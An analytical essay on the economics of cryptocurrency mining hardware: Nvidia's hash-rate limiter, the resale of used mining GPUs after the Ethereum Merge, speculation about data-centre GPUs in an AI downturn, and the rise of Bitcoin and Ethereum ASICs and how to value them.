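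Nvidia also could not limit the cards it had already sold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported the company's assurance that it would not try. Smith and Cutress explained that a new driver would not have worked anyway, since miners could keep the old one. Eight months' worth of RTX 3080s therefore stayed unlimited, as did the RTX 3090 and AMD's entire range.

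The gaming laptops that miners were already buying in bulk had no hash-rate limit either. According to ForkLog's *Ethereum miners trigger gaming-laptop shortage as Nvidia tightens hash-rate limits*, a laptop's RTX 3060 could reach 49 MH/s, more than twice the speed of a limited desktop card. The laptops cost around $1,000 on eBay, about the same as the desktop card alone.

Most of these weaknesses would apply to any restriction on hardware that a maker has already sold. Such a restriction is strongest at the time of sale, because the maker can't easily repair it afterwards and people trying to break it keep what they learn. How long it lasts depends largely on how much money breaking it would bring in.

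### The price of a limited card

No published study appears to measure the limiter's effect on card prices. The natural test would compare limited and unlimited versions of the same model, which play games equally well and differ only in mining speed. But Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) continued a price series that counted both versions together, while noting that the unlimited ones "definitely carry a price premium". Wilson's StockX figures cover only Nvidia's own-brand cards, which TechSpot lists among the unlimited ones, so they don't allow the comparison either.

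The best figures are TechSpot's, from eBay sales in August 2021, when software had already restored 70 per cent of full mining speed. The last two rows of the table use the fuller pricing formula given earlier, in which a miner pays for expected mining income plus resale value. They are calculated as if miners were paying the unlimited card's price, expected to resell either version to a gamer at list price, and ignored the cost of electricity.

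| | RTX 3060 Ti | RTX 3080 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an unlimited card | $1,250 or more | $1,800 or more |
| Price of a limited card | About $850 | $1,400–1,500 |
| Discount on the limited card | About 32% | 17–22% |
| Most a miner would pay for a card at 50% speed | $825 | $1,250 |
| Most a miner would pay for a card at 70% speed | $995 | $1,470 |

If the limit had held at 50 per cent, both limited cards would have cost more than they were worth to a miner. At 70 per cent of full speed, the 3080 was worth about its market price and the 3060 Ti was a bargain. The extra speed was probably enough to bring miners back to the cards that Nvidia had set aside for gamers.

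Notebookcheck, summarising a PCMag report from early 2022, described interviews with miners who were happy to buy cards with the limiter that mined at 70 to 75 per cent of full speed. One called the limiter "pointless", and another had bought limited cards because resellers had taken everything else.

The size of the discount is uncertain. TechSpot gives only a minimum price for unlimited cards, and the own-brand RTX 3060 Ti sold for an average of $1,027 on StockX that summer, well below $1,250. Using that average, the discount would be about 17 per cent. However, the two figures cover different periods. Wilson's StockX average includes July, when ether was below $2,000, while TechSpot's sales took place after ether had passed $3,000.

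Even if measured accurately, the discount on limited cards would overstate what gamers saved. Miners who avoided limited cards competed harder for unlimited ones, which raised the price of unlimited cards. Slowing some cards also kept Ethereum's hash rate lower, so every unlimited card earned slightly more. Without the limiter, all RTX 3060 Tis would probably have sold for between $850 and $1,250, so a gamer saved less than the full $400 difference.

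### Comparing models over time

Tom's Hardware saw a possible early effect of the limiter in June 2021. Since mid-May, average eBay prices had fallen by 12.6 per cent for the RTX 3060 Ti, 11.5 per cent for the 3080 and 8.5 per cent for the 3070, the three models that had just received limited versions. The RTX 3090, which had no limit, fell by 4.4 per cent, and AMD's four cards fell by an average of 4.6 per cent.

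The limiter is unlikely to have caused this difference. Limited versions only started shipping in late May, so most of the cards in these sales must have been unlimited, and the limiter should have made those more expensive. Ether had also just crashed, and the prices of the 3080 and 3060 Ti followed ether's most closely in Wilson's data, so they would probably have fallen furthest even without a limiter. Nvidia's launch of two new models that month may also have contributed. eBay sales were also a small part of the market. Tom's Hardware counted about 30,000 sales there in a quarter when makers shipped roughly 2.8 million mid-range and high-end cards.

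Later figures are more favourable to Nvidia. Between July and October 2021 the average eBay price of an RTX 3060 Ti fell by 15 per cent, from $1,012 to $860, although ether had risen steeply. Over the same period the RTX 3090, which had no limiter, rose by 8 per cent and AMD's RX 6700 XT by 19 per cent, according to TechSpot's figures. Cards with the limiter made up a growing share of 3060 Ti sales, and their lower prices pulled the average down. But AMD launched the competing RX 6600 XT in August, and TechSpot thought Nvidia had responded by shipping more 3060 Tis, which would have lowered the price even without the limiter.

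Prices of limited models also moved less. From July to December, the highest monthly average price of each of the six Nvidia models with limited versions was 8 to 18 per cent above its lowest. The gap was 20 per cent for the RTX 3090 and 11 to 34 per cent for AMD's cards, excluding the RX 6600, which launched during the period. In November, AMD's prices rose by 9 per cent and Nvidia's by 6. TechSpot suspected that AMD's rose more partly because its cards had no mining restriction and partly because it sold fewer of them. These differences are consistent with miners having less influence on the price of limited cards.

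Even with the limiter, Nvidia's cards sold for far more than list price. In December 2021 TechSpot found them selling on eBay for an average of 114 per cent above list, compared with 92 per cent for AMD's. Even the discounted RTX 3060 Ti cost more than twice its $399 list price in August. Gamers were still competing with each other for too few cards, and the limiter did not increase the number Nvidia could make.

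### What the delay was worth

The limiter gained Nvidia time. In December 2021, Ethereum's developers still expected mining to end in the first half of 2022. If they had met that date, the full workaround would have arrived only weeks before mining ended, or after. The Merge came in September instead, so miners could run the limited cards at full speed for four months.

Those months were worth little by then. In May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to earn back its price, according to a Tom's Hardware report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Hardly anyone expected Ethereum mining to last that long. Miners who already owned cards with the limiter could earn more from them, but the workaround gave them little reason to buy new ones.

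The limiter also made Nvidia look as if it was on gamers' side, which had some commercial value after the complaints of 2018. The label on the box let gamers who knew that the two versions were equally good for games choose the cheaper one, as TechSpot advised its readers to do. TechSpot tested a limited RTX 3080 from Asus and found that it had the same gaming performance, cooler and temperatures as the unlimited version. The limited card was worse for anyone who wanted to mine a little on the side, but the discount partly made up for that.

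By 2022 the discount on limited cards was disappearing. Users of the hardware forum HardForum, including legcramp, compared prices some time before the Merge. They found a gap of about $100 between limited and unlimited RTX 3060 Tis, and none between limited and unlimited RTX 3080s. These are only a few buyers' observations, but they fit the formula, since little mining time was left and workarounds had narrowed the gap in mining speed.

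Card prices fell by an average of 15 per cent in May 2022, the month in which software restored full mining speed on most models. They should have risen if the limiter had been holding them down. GameSpot's *Nvidia's Crypto Mining Preventions Breached As GPU Prices Normalize* attributed the fall to lower mining profits and a growing supply of chips. Ether's price was falling at the time, which reduced miners' demand by far more than the faster cards raised it.

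## What happened to used mining cards

Mining does not use up a graphics card, so miners still owned millions of working cards when mining ether stopped paying enough. They could keep running the cards, sell them or store them. Gamers hoped that many used cards would be sold cheaply. Miners released the most cards in 2022, after most of the fall in prices.

### When a miner sells

A miner who already owns a card should keep it running while its daily income exceeds its electricity cost. Vice's *Ethereum Miners Are Selling Their Graphics Cards* did this calculation for AMD's Radeon RX 580 in the summer of 2017, when ether fell from about $360 to $210 in roughly a month. The card cost about 40 cents a day to run. Its income fell from $5.50 a day to $1.89 because ether had fallen and the network's hash rate had grown by 43 per cent. The card would still have covered its electricity cost until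 ether fell to about $44. For a miner paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice the rate Vice assumed, the break-even price was $99.

Miners were nevertheless selling that July, because an owner does better to sell a card when its resale price is likely to fall by more than the card would earn from mining. According to Tom's Hardware, an RTX 3080 sold on eBay for an average of $899 in May 2022 and $728 in June, so an owner who waited a month lost $171 in resale value. Even the faster RTX 3080 Ti was earning only about $3.50 a day in May, or $105 over 30 days.

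Many miners kept mining anyway. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) suggests that a lot of them expected to mine another coin at a profit or doubted that the Merge would ever happen. They had some reason for doubt. HIVE, a large Canadian mining company, recalled that for five years the Merge had been expected within six to twelve months.

A sale doesn't necessarily bring a card back to gamers. Vice counted 57 completed eBay sales of Ethereum mining rigs in May 2017, 120 in June and 277 in the first part of July. Sellers' messages suggested that many were giving up mining, but the buyer of a complete rig is almost certainly another miner, perhaps one with cheaper electricity.

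### Why old cards stayed in service

An old card calculates hashes as fast as it did when new, and its extra power consumption matters little during a boom, so miners bid up used cards along with new ones. In spring 2021, Tom's Hardware found three- and four-year-old AMD cards with eight gigabytes of memory selling for double their launch prices. In January 2022, previous-generation cards still sold for an average of 66 per cent above their launch list prices, and the best mining cards for the money had the largest markups.

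The used market therefore did little to help gamers when shops ran out of new cards. Miners kept or bought used cards that would normally have gone to people on small budgets. PC Gamer's *Cryptocurrency miners are selling used graphics cards at a huge markup* examined an eight-card rig that sold on eBay during the 2017–18 boom. After subtracting the other parts, it estimated that the buyer had paid about $463 for each used RX 580, roughly double the list price. At the profit in Vice's July example, $1.49 a day, a card would have taken more than 300 days to earn that much.

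### Sales before 2022

The sell-off of mid-2017 barely helped gamers. HotHardware's *CoinDash ICO Hacked, Ethereum Price Plummets And Used GPUs Flood The Market* reported a surge of used RX 470s on eBay, but the cards still cost about $220, above their $179 list price. By August ether was back near $300, and the boom resumed.

The bust of 2018 lasted longer. By late in the year, ether was below $140. TechPowerUp found that the price of a new RX 580 had fallen from over $700 in January to under $200, and that of AMD's best gaming card, the Vega 64, from more than $1,500 to $399. In December a used RX 570 averaged $94 on eBay, 37 per cent less than a new one, according to TechSpot. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti kept much more of its value, selling used for $618, only 12 per cent less than a new RTX 2080 of about the same speed. Miners had favoured cheap AMD cards, which probably explains part of the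 difference.

China's 2021 crackdown forced miners to sell for a different reason. Provinces cut off their power, so a card there earned nothing regardless of the price of ether. The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site* (2021) describes one owner who cut the price of a batch of RTX 3060s from 2,200 to 2,899 yuan each to 1,760 yuan, about $270. The same model had averaged $874 on eBay in early June. Another owner wanted about $1,000 each for gaming laptops that had been used for mining, and prospective buyers thought even half that was too much.

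The gap between Chinese and American prices was so large partly because of the terms of sale. The owner of the RTX 3060s would sell only in bulk and in person, and another seller required buyers to collect the cards from a power station on the Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet. Ethereum's hash rate fell by more than 20 per cent after May, then recovered and kept growing, so many of these cards probably went back to mining elsewhere.

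### Prices fell before the flood

The table shows average eBay prices for four cards during 2022, as calculated by Tom's Hardware, and the number of RTX 3080s sold. The RX 5700 XT was one of the best mining cards of its generation. The GTX 1650 was of little use for mining Ethereum.

| Period | RTX 3080 | RTX 3080s sold | RTX 3060 Ti | RX 5700 XT | GTX 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $1,613 | 1,569 | $923 | $810 | $281 |
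| May 2022 | $899 | 1,197 | $579 | $449 | $175 |
| June 2022 | $728 | 1,134 | $461 | $314 | $155 |
| August 2022 | $665 | 1,066 | $424 | $276 | $138 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | 402 | $390 | $218 | $127 |
| October 2022 | $562 | 2,038 | $320 | $177 | $126 |
| December 2022 | $616 | 2,000 | $332 | $168 | $124 |
| January 2023 | $588 | 1,522 | $331 | $165 | $122 |

Between January and August the price of an RTX 3080 fell by 59 per cent, and the number sold fell by a third. If miners had been selling large numbers of cards on eBay, sales should have risen. A fall in both price and sales suggests weaker demand, and miners had good reason to stop buying because the price of ether had dropped. It started the year at around $3,700, and *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* (Gordon, 2022) put it at $1,068 in mid-June.

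eBay covers only part of the market, and cards were also coming out elsewhere. Peddie, in *AIB shortage turns into a glut*, described speculators who had hoarded cards in 2021 and could no longer sell them at a profit. Street merchants in Asia ended up selling some of them very cheaply, still in their original boxes.

Sales of used cards on eBay rose sharply after the Merge, with buyers taking almost twice as many RTX 3080s in October as in August, at an average price 15 per cent lower. Just after the switch, Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* predicted a massive fall, but by December the card cost slightly more than in the two weeks before mining ended. About 98 per cent of the RTX 3080's price fall between January 2022 and January 2023 came before the Merge, as did 92 per cent of the RX 5700 XT's. The switch was widely expected, so buyers had already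 stopped paying extra for the income a card could earn from mining. Nvidia's expensive new RTX 40 cards may also have supported prices.

Mining explains only part of the decline. Over the year the RX 5700 XT lost 80 per cent of its value and the GTX 1650 lost 57 per cent. Hardly any miners were selling GTX 1650s, so most of that card's fall must have come from better supply and from gamers who could again afford faster cards.

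### Used cards against new ones

Tom's Hardware estimated that about 20 million GPUs were mining Ethereum before the Merge. Dividing the network's hash rate by that number gives about 44 MH/s per GPU, which is plausible for a mix of old and new cards, though the true number of GPUs would be somewhat lower if custom machines did much of the mining. Dow (2022), in *Add-in board unit sales continue to slide in Q3*, reported that makers shipped 6.9 million new desktop cards between July and September 2022. At that pace, 20 million GPUs equalled nearly nine months of shipments.

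Used cards limit what shops can charge for new ones, because shoppers can buy either. In June 2022 new cards cost only 13 per cent more than the same models on eBay, and Tom's Hardware advised buying new. By October a new RTX 3080 cost $700, 25 per cent more than a used one.

Sixteen months before the Merge, Nvidia warned investors that changes to Ethereum could increase resales of its GPUs and reduce demand for new ones, according to The Block's *Nvidia* (2021). NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) repeated the warning after the Merge and added that resales could push down retail prices.

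It is hard to say how many sales the makers lost to used cards. Dow found that shipments of new cards fell by a third in one quarter, but pandemic demand was fading at the same time and distributors still held unsold stock. AMD's shipments fell by 67 per cent and Nvidia's by 27 per cent, although miners had preferred Nvidia's recent models. Competition from used mining cards alone would not explain why AMD's shipments fell further.

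### How worn the cards were

Buyers could not tell whether a card had been used for mining. At an AMD event in August 2017, people asked whether the company could build a counter into its cards to record hours of use. AMD made no commitment, according to PC Gamer's *Popular cryptocurrency GPUs are finally back in stock, but prices remain inflated*, and a counter would not have helped with the cards already sold.

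The evidence on wear is thin but mostly reassuring. Rock Paper Shotgun, a games site, cited tests by the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips in which cards that had run around the clock for months were at worst negligibly slower than new ones. Overheated memory seems to be the more serious risk. Tom's Hardware described an RTX 3080 from a miner whose memory reached 104 to 106°C in games. After servicing, the memory ran at 74 to 80°C, and the card was as fast as any other RTX 3080 the site had tested. Tom's Hardware had also heard of an RTX 3080 with only eight of its ten gigabytes of memory still working. Speed tests leave out cards that have failed, so they are weak evidence of how often mining causes failure.

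In June 2022 used cards on eBay cost on average about 11.5 per cent less than new ones. That discount had to cover wear, a shorter or missing warranty and the risk of fraud, which suggests that most buyers did not expect serious damage. However, the average includes cards that were never used for mining, so buyers may have demanded a larger discount on cards they knew had been.

### Where the idle GPUs went

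Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 41 per cent of Ethereum's hash rate moved to other coins on the day of the Merge. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with nearly the same mining puzzle, grew sixfold. Most of these miners left within days because so many were sharing the rewards of much smaller networks. Tom's Hardware calculated that most GPUs earned less than 50 cents a day. At that income, a card drawing 300 watts breaks even only if electricity costs less than about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

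Five months after Ethereum ended mining, hardware equal to at least 12 per cent of its old hash rate was still mining. In online forums, Kiffer and colleagues found miners who were betting on a coin's future price, heating their homes with the cards or carrying on out of conviction. Some of the hardware was not graphics cards but custom Ethash machines, which could only move to Ethereum's offshoots.

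Other owners rented out their GPUs through online marketplaces, and some large companies tried to turn theirs into data centres for AI and scientific computing. HIVE had 38,000 Nvidia GPUs. Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing* reported that HIVE's trial service was earning a little over $1 million a year. That is about $26 per GPU across the whole fleet, though the trial probably used only some of the GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptominers Repurpose GPU Farms Amid AI Hardware Shortage* reported that HIVE was aiming for $10 million in 2024, or about 72 cents per GPU per day. The hoped-for $100 million a year would have been about $7.20 per GPU per day, closer to what a good card earned from mining ether during the boom.

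Hut 8, another large miner, made nearly $17 million from such computing services in 2022, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Most of that year came before the Merge, so little of the money can have come from cards that the Merge left idle. Kiffer and colleagues noted that both companies were reporting major losses.

These cases account for only a small part of the 20 million. In October 2022, eBay buyers bought about 18,500 cards of the models that Tom's Hardware tracked, excluding the newly launched RTX 4090. That is fewer than one for every thousand GPUs that had been mining. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the rest reached gamers by other routes, sat in storage or were scrapped.

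### Cards no gamer would buy

In early September 2022 the owner of an RTX 3080 could still sell it for 87 per cent of its original list price, because gamers wanted it. Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards had no display outputs, so their owners could sell them only to other miners or to people who needed a GPU just for calculation. Most of the miners left the market later that month, when the Merge ended mining on Ethereum.

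Little is known about what happened to the roughly $550 million worth of CMPs that Nvidia sold. The eBay averages from Tom's Hardware cover only gaming models, and no comparable price record for CMPs seems to exist. CMP owners gave up little by keeping their cards, so CMPs probably made up a disproportionate share of the hash rate that stayed on small coins.

### Would an AI downturn free chips?

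Data-centre GPUs are more like the CMP than gaming cards are, since they usually have no display outputs and many do not fit into an ordinary PC. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 used Nvidia V100s, a data-centre GPU launched in 2018 at about $10,000, and ran AI models on it for a year. They paid $215 per GPU in May 2024 and $170 in July. By March 2026 the price was $50 to $60, having halved about every 11 months.

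Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to V100 prices since launch and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curve fits their market data almost perfectly, but it gives a price of about $715 for May 2024, more than three times what they paid. The gap may be because single listings cost much more than bulk purchases. Even so, the prices they paid are better evidence than the curve.

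V100s are cheap to buy, but running them takes other hardware and a lot of electricity. Running a 70-billion-parameter language model, the cluster produced 0.20 tokens (pieces of words) a second per dollar spent on GPUs, but the GPUs made up only about a third of its $22,000 replacement cost. Counting the other parts, it produced about 0.07 tokens a second per dollar, barely more than the 0.06 from a complete $600,000 server with eight of Nvidia's much newer B200s. It also used far more energy per token, and Cao and colleagues concluded that such a cluster pays off only where electricity is cheap.

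The V100's price collapsed while demand for AI computing was booming, whereas mining booms had made old cards more valuable. Data centres that are short of power have a reason to replace old GPUs that still earn more than they cost to run, because newer ones in the same place would earn far more. In an AI downturn, operators would have spare power and fewer new chips to install, so they might keep old ones longer.

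In a downturn, chip owners would also have to choose, as miners did, between selling their chips and running them. A company that has already paid for its chips, building and power connection will rent the chips out at almost any price that covers electricity and staff, or use them for its own work. It would get little for them second-hand because gamers would not buy them. A downturn would therefore probably make rented computing cheaper before it put many chips on the used market.

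Bankrupt owners would be the main exception, because they might have to sell large batches quickly, as Chinese miners did in 2021. Small buyers would struggle to use these chips. The V100s needed special boards that link four GPUs, along with servers and fast network equipment. Cao and colleagues tested every used GPU before installing it and kept 10 per cent extra to cover failures. Many of the newest AI servers also need liquid cooling and far more power than an ordinary office can supply, so the most likely buyers would be other data centres.

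## The move to specialised mining chips

When Ethereum mining ended, the owner of a mining-only card could still use it for other calculations. An ASIC, a chip designed for a single task, has no other use. Miners accepted this in return for speed. In Bitcoin, the speed gain was so large that ASICs made mining on graphics cards unprofitable soon after the first machines shipped in 2013. In Ethereum, the gain was small, and graphics cards did most of the mining until the Merge.

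### Why Bitcoin's puzzle suited a custom chip

Each attempt at Bitcoin's puzzle runs the block's header through the SHA-256 hash function twice. The function has 64 rounds of additions, simple logic and moving bits around. It needs hardly any memory, and no attempt depends on any other, so a designer can make a chip faster by filling it with copies of one small circuit. Taylor points out that ordinary processors carry extra circuits for less regular programs, which waste power and space during mining.

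The puzzle also never changed, so a designer could count on years of demand for the same circuit. Steady demand matters because most of the cost of a custom chip comes before the first one ships. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that began taking orders for ASIC miners in June 2012, needed about $500,000 for masks, the patterns a foundry uses to print a chip.

A custom chip that halves the cost of a job pays for its design once the job would otherwise have cost twice as much as the design. Xie, Davidson and colleagues (2018), in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, call their version of this test the two-for-two rule. Bitcoin mining easily met the test. At the end of 2012, miners received 3,600 coins a day, worth about $47,000, so eleven days of payouts equalled the cost of the masks.

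### From processors to ASICs in Bitcoin

In the early years, a fast six-core processor reached 33 MH/s. GPUs began to replace these processors in October 2010. In June 2011 some miners moved to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. FPGAs used far less electricity than GPUs but cost more for the same speed. The table uses figures from Taylor and from Xie and colleagues.

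| Machine | Type | Speed | Power | Price | Speed per dollar | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 | Graphics card | 675 MH/s | About 200 W | $450 | 1.5 MH/s | 3.4 MH/s |
| Four-chip board | FPGA | 860 MH/s | 39 W | $1,060 | 0.8 MH/s | 22 MH/s |
| Avalon (January 2013) | ASIC | 66,000 MH/s | 600 W | $1,299 | 51 MH/s | 110 MH/s |
| Antminer S9 (2016) | ASIC | 13,500,000 MH/s | 1,323 W | $2,100 | 6,400 MH/s | 10,200 MH/s |

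The first commercial ASIC machine performed more than 30 times better per dollar and per watt than a good graphics card, although its maker, Avalon, used an old manufacturing process. The first customer, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik, received his machine on 30 January 2013. It had cost 108 bitcoin and earned about 15 on its first day. At that rate, it would have paid for itself in just over a week.

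Mining machines quickly became more efficient. Song and Aste (2020), in *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased*, list the most efficient Bitcoin hardware at each date. A machine released in October 2013 used less than a sixth of the energy per attempt of the January Avalon, and one from 2020 used about a three-hundredth. They estimate that the network's hash rate doubled every 261 days before ASICs arrived and every 38 days from early 2013 to early 2015.

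This growth made graphics cards unprofitable because they used so much electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AMD 7970 used $1.42 of electricity a day for every 1,000 MH/s, and an Avalon used about 4 cents. As the network's hash rate grew, each 1,000 MH/s earned fewer coins. Once those coins were worth less than $1.42 a day, running the card would have lost money even if the card had been free, while the Avalon still earned far more than its electricity cost.

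Early ASIC buyers faced a large risk of late delivery. Butterfly Labs promised 20 to 50 times as many coins per dollar as a GPU and planned to ship in November 2012. Its chip used four to eight times the expected power, the machines needed a redesign, and the company took almost another year to fill its orders. By Taylor's estimate of how fast a machine's income shrinks, a machine delivered six months late loses about 81 per cent of its lifetime coins. Large mining firms therefore negotiated to get the first machines from each batch.

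Some makers kept their machines and mined with them. Three Chinese founders started ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from dominating Bitcoin. The company raised about $160,000 by selling shares online, mined with its own chips, and only later sold hardware. A company that can mine with its chips has no reason to sell them for less than it expects to earn from them.

Litecoin's puzzle was meant to resist specialised chips by requiring memory, but it required too little. *Scrypt Mining with ASICs* (2022) describes a theoretical chip for the puzzle that would be about 12 times as fast as AMD's R9 290X graphics card at the same 300 watts. Commercial machines did much better. One on sale for $1,500 in late 2018 ran at 620 MH/s on 750 watts, about 300 times the graphics card's speed per watt.

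### A smaller gain in Ethereum

Custom chips had much less to speed up in Ethash, Ethereum's memory-hard puzzle. *Time-Variant Proof-of-Work Using Error-Correction Codes* (2020) divides the work into reading from memory, which takes about as long on an ASIC as on any other chip, and mixing the data into a running calculation, which is much faster on an ASIC. If reading takes nine tenths of the time, a chip that does the mixing instantly is only 11 per cent faster overall.

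An Ethash ASIC can still gain speed from more memory. According to *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021), the Chinese company Bitmain released the first widely known one in 2018. Innosilicon sold a faster one, the A10. At 485 MH/s, an A10 has to read about four terabytes a second, so its buyers were also paying for a lot of fast memory.

Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues collected machine prices and speeds at the end of 2018 for *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (2019). The table's last column shows how long each machine would have taken to pay for itself under their assumptions of ether at $126, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and no change in difficulty.

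| Machine | Speed | Power | Price | Price per MH/s | Speed per watt | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 graphics card | 31.3 MH/s | 110 W | $185 | $5.91 | 0.28 MH/s | About 1,050 days |
| Bitmain Antminer E3 | 190 MH/s | 760 W | $654 | $3.44 | 0.25 MH/s | About 730 days |
| Innosilicon A10 | 485 MH/s | 850 W | $5,399 | $11.13 | 0.57 MH/s | About 1,230 days |

The E3 was cheaper than graphics cards for the same speed but used slightly more electricity. The A10 did twice as much mining per watt as the card, in line with the estimate in *EIP-1057*, but cost nearly twice as much per unit of speed. The card's row makes it look slightly better than it was by leaving out the computer it plugs into. However, miners could later sell the card to gamers, unlike the E3 or A10.

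Machines in use could also fall short of their advertised speed. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, found a miner with more than 300 A10s that ran at a median speed of 374 MH/s, against an advertised 500. Some of these may have been a slower version that Innosilicon also sold, which ran at 365 MH/s and drew only 650 watts, or the owner may have slowed the machines down to save power.

Graphics cards improved in the meantime. McDonald estimates that the efficiency of typical Ethereum mining hardware rose from 0.17 MH/s per watt in 2015 to 0.48 in 2022, most of the way to the A10's figure. Nvidia and AMD could spread the cost of each new design over millions of gamers, whereas an ASIC maker had to recover it from miners alone, while Ethereum's developers kept announcing that mining would soon end.

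Developers could also threaten to change the puzzle. *EIP-1057* proposed a replacement for Ethash that would have made existing ASICs useless for mining ether, but Ethereum never adopted it. Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency, changed its puzzle from time to time, and Karakostas and colleagues knew of no ASICs for it. By their measure of how evenly a coin rewards small and large investors, Bitcoin did worse than Ethereum, Monero or Litecoin. Litecoin did best, even though it had efficient ASICs. They attributed this to the small number of machines on the market. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether a puzzle keeps ASICs out.

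Ethereum's ASICs took some demand away from graphics cards, since both kinds of hardware competed for the same fixed payout of coins. Nobody knows how much, because estimates of the ASICs' share of the network differ widely. Unlike Bitcoin's ASICs in 2013, they did not end the competition between miners and gamers for graphics cards.

### What a machine with one use is worth

The price formula for graphics cards has two parts, the income a miner expects from the card and the resale price the miner hopes to get. An ASIC has almost no resale value except to another miner, so its price should follow the coin's price much more closely than a graphics card's does.

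Because electricity is a fixed cost, the price of a specialised mining machine can move by a larger percentage than the price of the coin, as with a graphics card used for mining. In December 2018 an Antminer E3 earned about $2.35 a day and used $1.46 of electricity. A 10 per cent rise in the price of ether would have raised the machine's daily profit by 26 per cent. Its value would have risen by the same percentage if miners expected to run it for as long.

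ASICs also lose value as better ones arrive. *JaxNet* (2020), a white paper for a blockchain project, describes prices that are highest in the first few weeks after release, then fall quickly until newer models make the old one unprofitable. A white paper is weak evidence for a claim about prices, but the pattern is consistent with machines earning most of their coins early.

### A bundle of options

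Yaish and Zohar argue that adding up the profit a miner expects each day is the wrong way to value an ASIC, because the owner can turn it off. Each day the owner has the right, but not the obligation, to exchange a certain amount of electricity for a certain number of coins. In finance such a right is a call option, so the value of an ASIC is the sum of the values of a long series of call options. On the day itself, each option is worth the value of that day's coins minus the cost of the electricity, or nothing if the electricity would cost more than the coins are worth.

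They give a small example to show how to price an option in advance. A coin costs $400 today and will be worth either $800 or $200 tomorrow, with equal probability. A machine will earn exactly one coin tomorrow if its owner pays $250 for electricity. If the coin's price goes up, the owner makes $550. If it goes down, the owner leaves the machine off and makes nothing. The average is $275, so that looks like a fair price for the right to use the machine.

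But anyone can get the same result for less. An investor borrows $183.33, adds $183.33 of their own money and buys eleven twelfths of a coin, ignoring interest. If the coin goes to $800, the holding is worth $733.33, which leaves $550 after repaying the loan. If it goes to $200, the holding is worth $183.33, just enough to repay the loan. The machine's owner would have got the same amounts, so the right to use the machine is worth $183.33, and a buyer who pays $275 overpays by $91.67.

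Volatility, the size of the swings in a coin's price, makes the option more valuable because bigger swings add to the owner's gains but not to the losses. Suppose the coin will either triple to $1,200 or fall to a third, $133.33. The owner makes $950 in the good case and still loses nothing in the bad one, and the same method gives a value of $237.50. Yaish and Zohar estimate that an ASIC bought in June 2019 would have been worth 16 per cent more if Bitcoin's volatility had been at its historical peak. They also estimate that waiting a month for delivery can reduce a machine's value by 30 per cent.

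They compared their option values with Amazon prices for the Antminer S9, then the most common Bitcoin miner. The market price was higher than the option value and closer to the value implied by a simple forecast that Bitcoin would keep growing at its recent rate. They concluded that miners were probably overpaying and that a changing mix of coins and bonds designed to imitate an ASIC would have earned more than the machine.

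The model's weak point is that it takes the network's hash rate as given. In practice, difficulty tends to rise and fall with the coin's price, which makes a machine's income less variable than the price. Volatility therefore probably adds less to the machine's value than Yaish and Zohar estimate. They suggest including this effect in later work.

### Mining machines in the customs records

Makers of ASICs rarely publish how many they sell. *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), used customs records instead. All the major producers are in mainland China, so Chinese export records cover most of the machines that went abroad.

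The paper uses two Chinese customs codes that Bitmain's website and other public sources link to mining machines. About 32 per cent of mainland exports under these codes went to Hong Kong, which re-exports many Chinese goods and does little mining of its own. The paper therefore leaves out shipments from the mainland to Hong Kong and counts Hong Kong's re-exports to other countries. From these records it builds a monthly index of each country's imports from January 2018 to August 2023, with the 2018 average set at 100.

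To find surges, they fitted a trend to each country's earlier imports and measured how far later imports rose above it, in units of the usual scatter around the trend. They dated the start of each surge to the month that made the average excess largest. They then regressed the excess on Bitcoin's price and volatility, hardware prices, and local conditions such as temperature and electricity prices, using quarterly data for 45 countries from 2019 to early 2023.

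Bitcoin's average price rose from $10,931 in 2020 to $46,959 in 2021, and the paper's index of ASIC prices rose from 100 to 395. Imports tended to be higher when Bitcoin's price was higher, and lower when ASICs were more expensive. These price changes and a small fall in volatility imply a rise of 0.75 in excess imports, almost the same as the rise of 0.76 in the median country. Countries with cool weather and cheap electricity had larger surges.

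The ASIC price index adjusts prices for energy efficiency and multiplies them by Bitcoin's network difficulty, because a miner cares about how many coins a machine will bring in. It therefore does not show what buyers paid. If a machine's price stays at $5,000 while difficulty doubles, the index doubles too, so it is wrong to say that ASICs became four times as expensive in 2021.

The index is useful instead for testing whether the cost of hardware follows expected income. Under the formula for cards that miners buy, a machine's price divided by the coins it earns each day should rise in proportion to the coin's price. The index is roughly that ratio, and it rose 3.9-fold while Bitcoin's price rose 4.3-fold. The comparison uses only two yearly averages, and the efficiency adjustment gives old, inefficient machines a lot of weight, but the figures are close enough to support the idea that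 miners compete away most of the gain.

The same feature makes the index poor evidence of slow supply. It rises when factories respond slowly to a boom, because machine prices go up, but it also rises when they respond quickly, because the new machines raise the mining difficulty.

Import volumes are better evidence. Their 12-month average peaked in early 2022 at about 25 per cent above its 2018 level, after the price of Bitcoin had more than quadrupled from one year to the next. The value of imports rose more than their volume, so the average machine became more expensive, as one would expect if factories could not make many more machines at short notice.

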